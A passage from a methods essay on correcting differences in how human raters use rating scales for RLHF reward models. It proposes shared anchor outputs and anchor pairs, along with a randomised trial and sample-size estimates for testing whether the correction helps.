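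In this version, if one vendor's raters judge only computer code and another's only medical advice, the reward model could score code as more harmful just because the code raters are stricter. Shared anchors prevent this, because R is the same for both vendors and only the thresholds can explain a difference in how their raters judged the anchors.

Estimating raters' thresholds and training the reward model together uses the information more fully but makes mistakes harder to find. If the reward model fails to recognise sarcasm, for example, people who rated many sarcastic outputs will seem to have odd thresholds. A sensible compromise would be to estimate the thresholds first, from the anchors and other shared outputs, and hold them fixed while training the reward model.

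Whichever method it uses, the company should keep the raw ratings so it can undo the correction if the anchors turn out to be bad.

### Anchor pairs for strength of preference

Most RLHF data are comparisons, and an anchor for comparisons has to be a pair of outputs for the same prompt, which all raters compare. These pairs are only useful when raters also report how much better one output is.

Suppose rater A says "slightly better" for differences of up to 15 points, "better" up to 40 and "much better" beyond that. Rater B is more reserved and puts the same two thresholds at 30 and 70. Three anchor pairs would show the difference:

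| | Pair 20 points apart | Pair 50 points apart | Pair 80 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | better | much better | much better |
| Rater B | slightly better | better | much better |

If rater A now calls an ordinary pair "much better" and rater B calls another pair "better", the company shouldn't assume that A saw the larger difference, because A's "much better" means anything over 40 points and B's "better" means between 30 and 70.

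The threshold model also works for comparisons between two outputs, with the difference R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂) replacing the single score. A scale with six options, like the one for HelpSteer3-Preference, has five thresholds. If a rater applies labels such as "much better" equally readily to either output, the middle threshold is zero and the other four form two pairs with equal size and opposite signs, so only two thresholds need to be estimated. The company can check this assumption by reversing the order of the outputs in an anchor pair for some raters.

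Anchor pairs are safer than single anchors. If one rater sees more harm than another by the same amount in every output, that difference cancels out when each rater compares two outputs, so it doesn't distort the correction. A mistaken correction also can't change which output a rater prefers, though it can make the preference too strong or too weak. That can still change the pooled result if the company adds up preference strengths across raters. The correction would also somewhat weaken the recorded preferences of a rater who perceives larger differences than other people and isn't just using stronger words.

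Raters who work in different languages need translated anchor pairs, and translation can make one output clumsier. A pilot with bilingual raters could show whether the difference in quality between the two outputs remains after translation.

### A trial

For the cheapest useful test, a company could hide a dozen anchors in an existing job in which several people judge each output. This doesn't require a reward model. The company would estimate each rater's strictness twice, once from the anchors and once from the ordinary shared outputs. If the two estimates hardly agree after allowing for random error, then raters use the scale differently for anchors than for other outputs, and there is little point in pursuing anchors further.

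The next step would be to simulate the use of anchors. Kaufmann and colleagues describe how researchers test RLHF methods with synthetic feedback, which a program generates from a known reward. They recommend it as a cheap first check but warn that it leaves out fatigue, distraction and misunderstanding. The simulated raters' thresholds should therefore drift, the raters should occasionally be careless, and some should have unusual values.

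The main trial would randomly assign raters to two groups. One group would have hidden anchors in its queue, and the other would rate the same number of additional ordinary outputs. Both groups would cost the same, which matters because a company could spend the money for anchors on more ratings instead.

Each group would rate one quality with known answers, such as how many of a prompt's explicit instructions an output breaks, and one contested quality, such as offensiveness. The researchers can compare corrected ratings of the first quality directly with the truth. For the contested quality, they need other evidence about whether the correction removed differences in how raters use the scale or differences in their opinions.

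Researchers could test a correction by creating a difference in scale use on purpose. They would tell a random half of the raters in each group to choose the higher rating whenever they hesitate between two, and would give those raters mostly outputs on one topic. If higher ratings mean worse outputs, that topic would look worse in the raw ratings for a reason the researchers know. A good correction should remove this effect while preserving real differences of opinion. If the researchers measure those differences separately, for instance with a questionnaire about what raters consider offensive, the answers should still predict the corrected ratings.

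The researchers would then train a reward model on each group's ratings, using the same starting model and training procedure, and test how well it predicts held-out judgements. These judgements should come from other people and be plain choices between two outputs, because a test on corrected ratings would favour the reward model trained on corrected ratings. For offensiveness, the researchers should report accuracy separately for people with majority and minority views, because a correction that improves predictions for the majority but worsens them for the minority would be removing opinions that it is supposed to preserve.

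Subtracting a noisy anchor rating can make unrelated answers look consistent, as von Davier and colleagues showed for vignettes, so higher agreement between raters would not show that the correction worked. To check for this, researchers could repeat the correction with each rater's anchor ratings replaced by those of another randomly chosen rater. If the swapped ratings raise agreement just as much, the benefit doesn't come from knowing how individual raters use the scale.

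The trial would have to be large, since the likely effect is small. Eckman and colleagues report an experiment with five versions of a labelling task. The share of "offensive" labels ranged from 52% to 59%, but the balanced accuracy of models trained on those labels differed by only two or three percentage points. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 70% to 72%, researchers would need about 8,000 held-out judgements for each reward model. About 3,000 in total would be enough if both reward models predict the same judgements and exactly one of them is right in 15% of cases. These figures assume independent judgements, so several from the same person would count for less. Researchers should also train each reward model several times from different random starting points, because two runs on identical data can differ by a percentage point or two.

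No reward model can predict held-out judgements perfectly when people disagree. Kaufmann and colleagues cite an earlier RLHF project in which the researchers agreed with Scale AI's workers on 46% of summarisation judgements, and with each other on only 60% of a small sample of tasks. The trial should therefore also measure how well one person's choices predict another's, so that readers can compare a gain of two points with how much improvement was possible.
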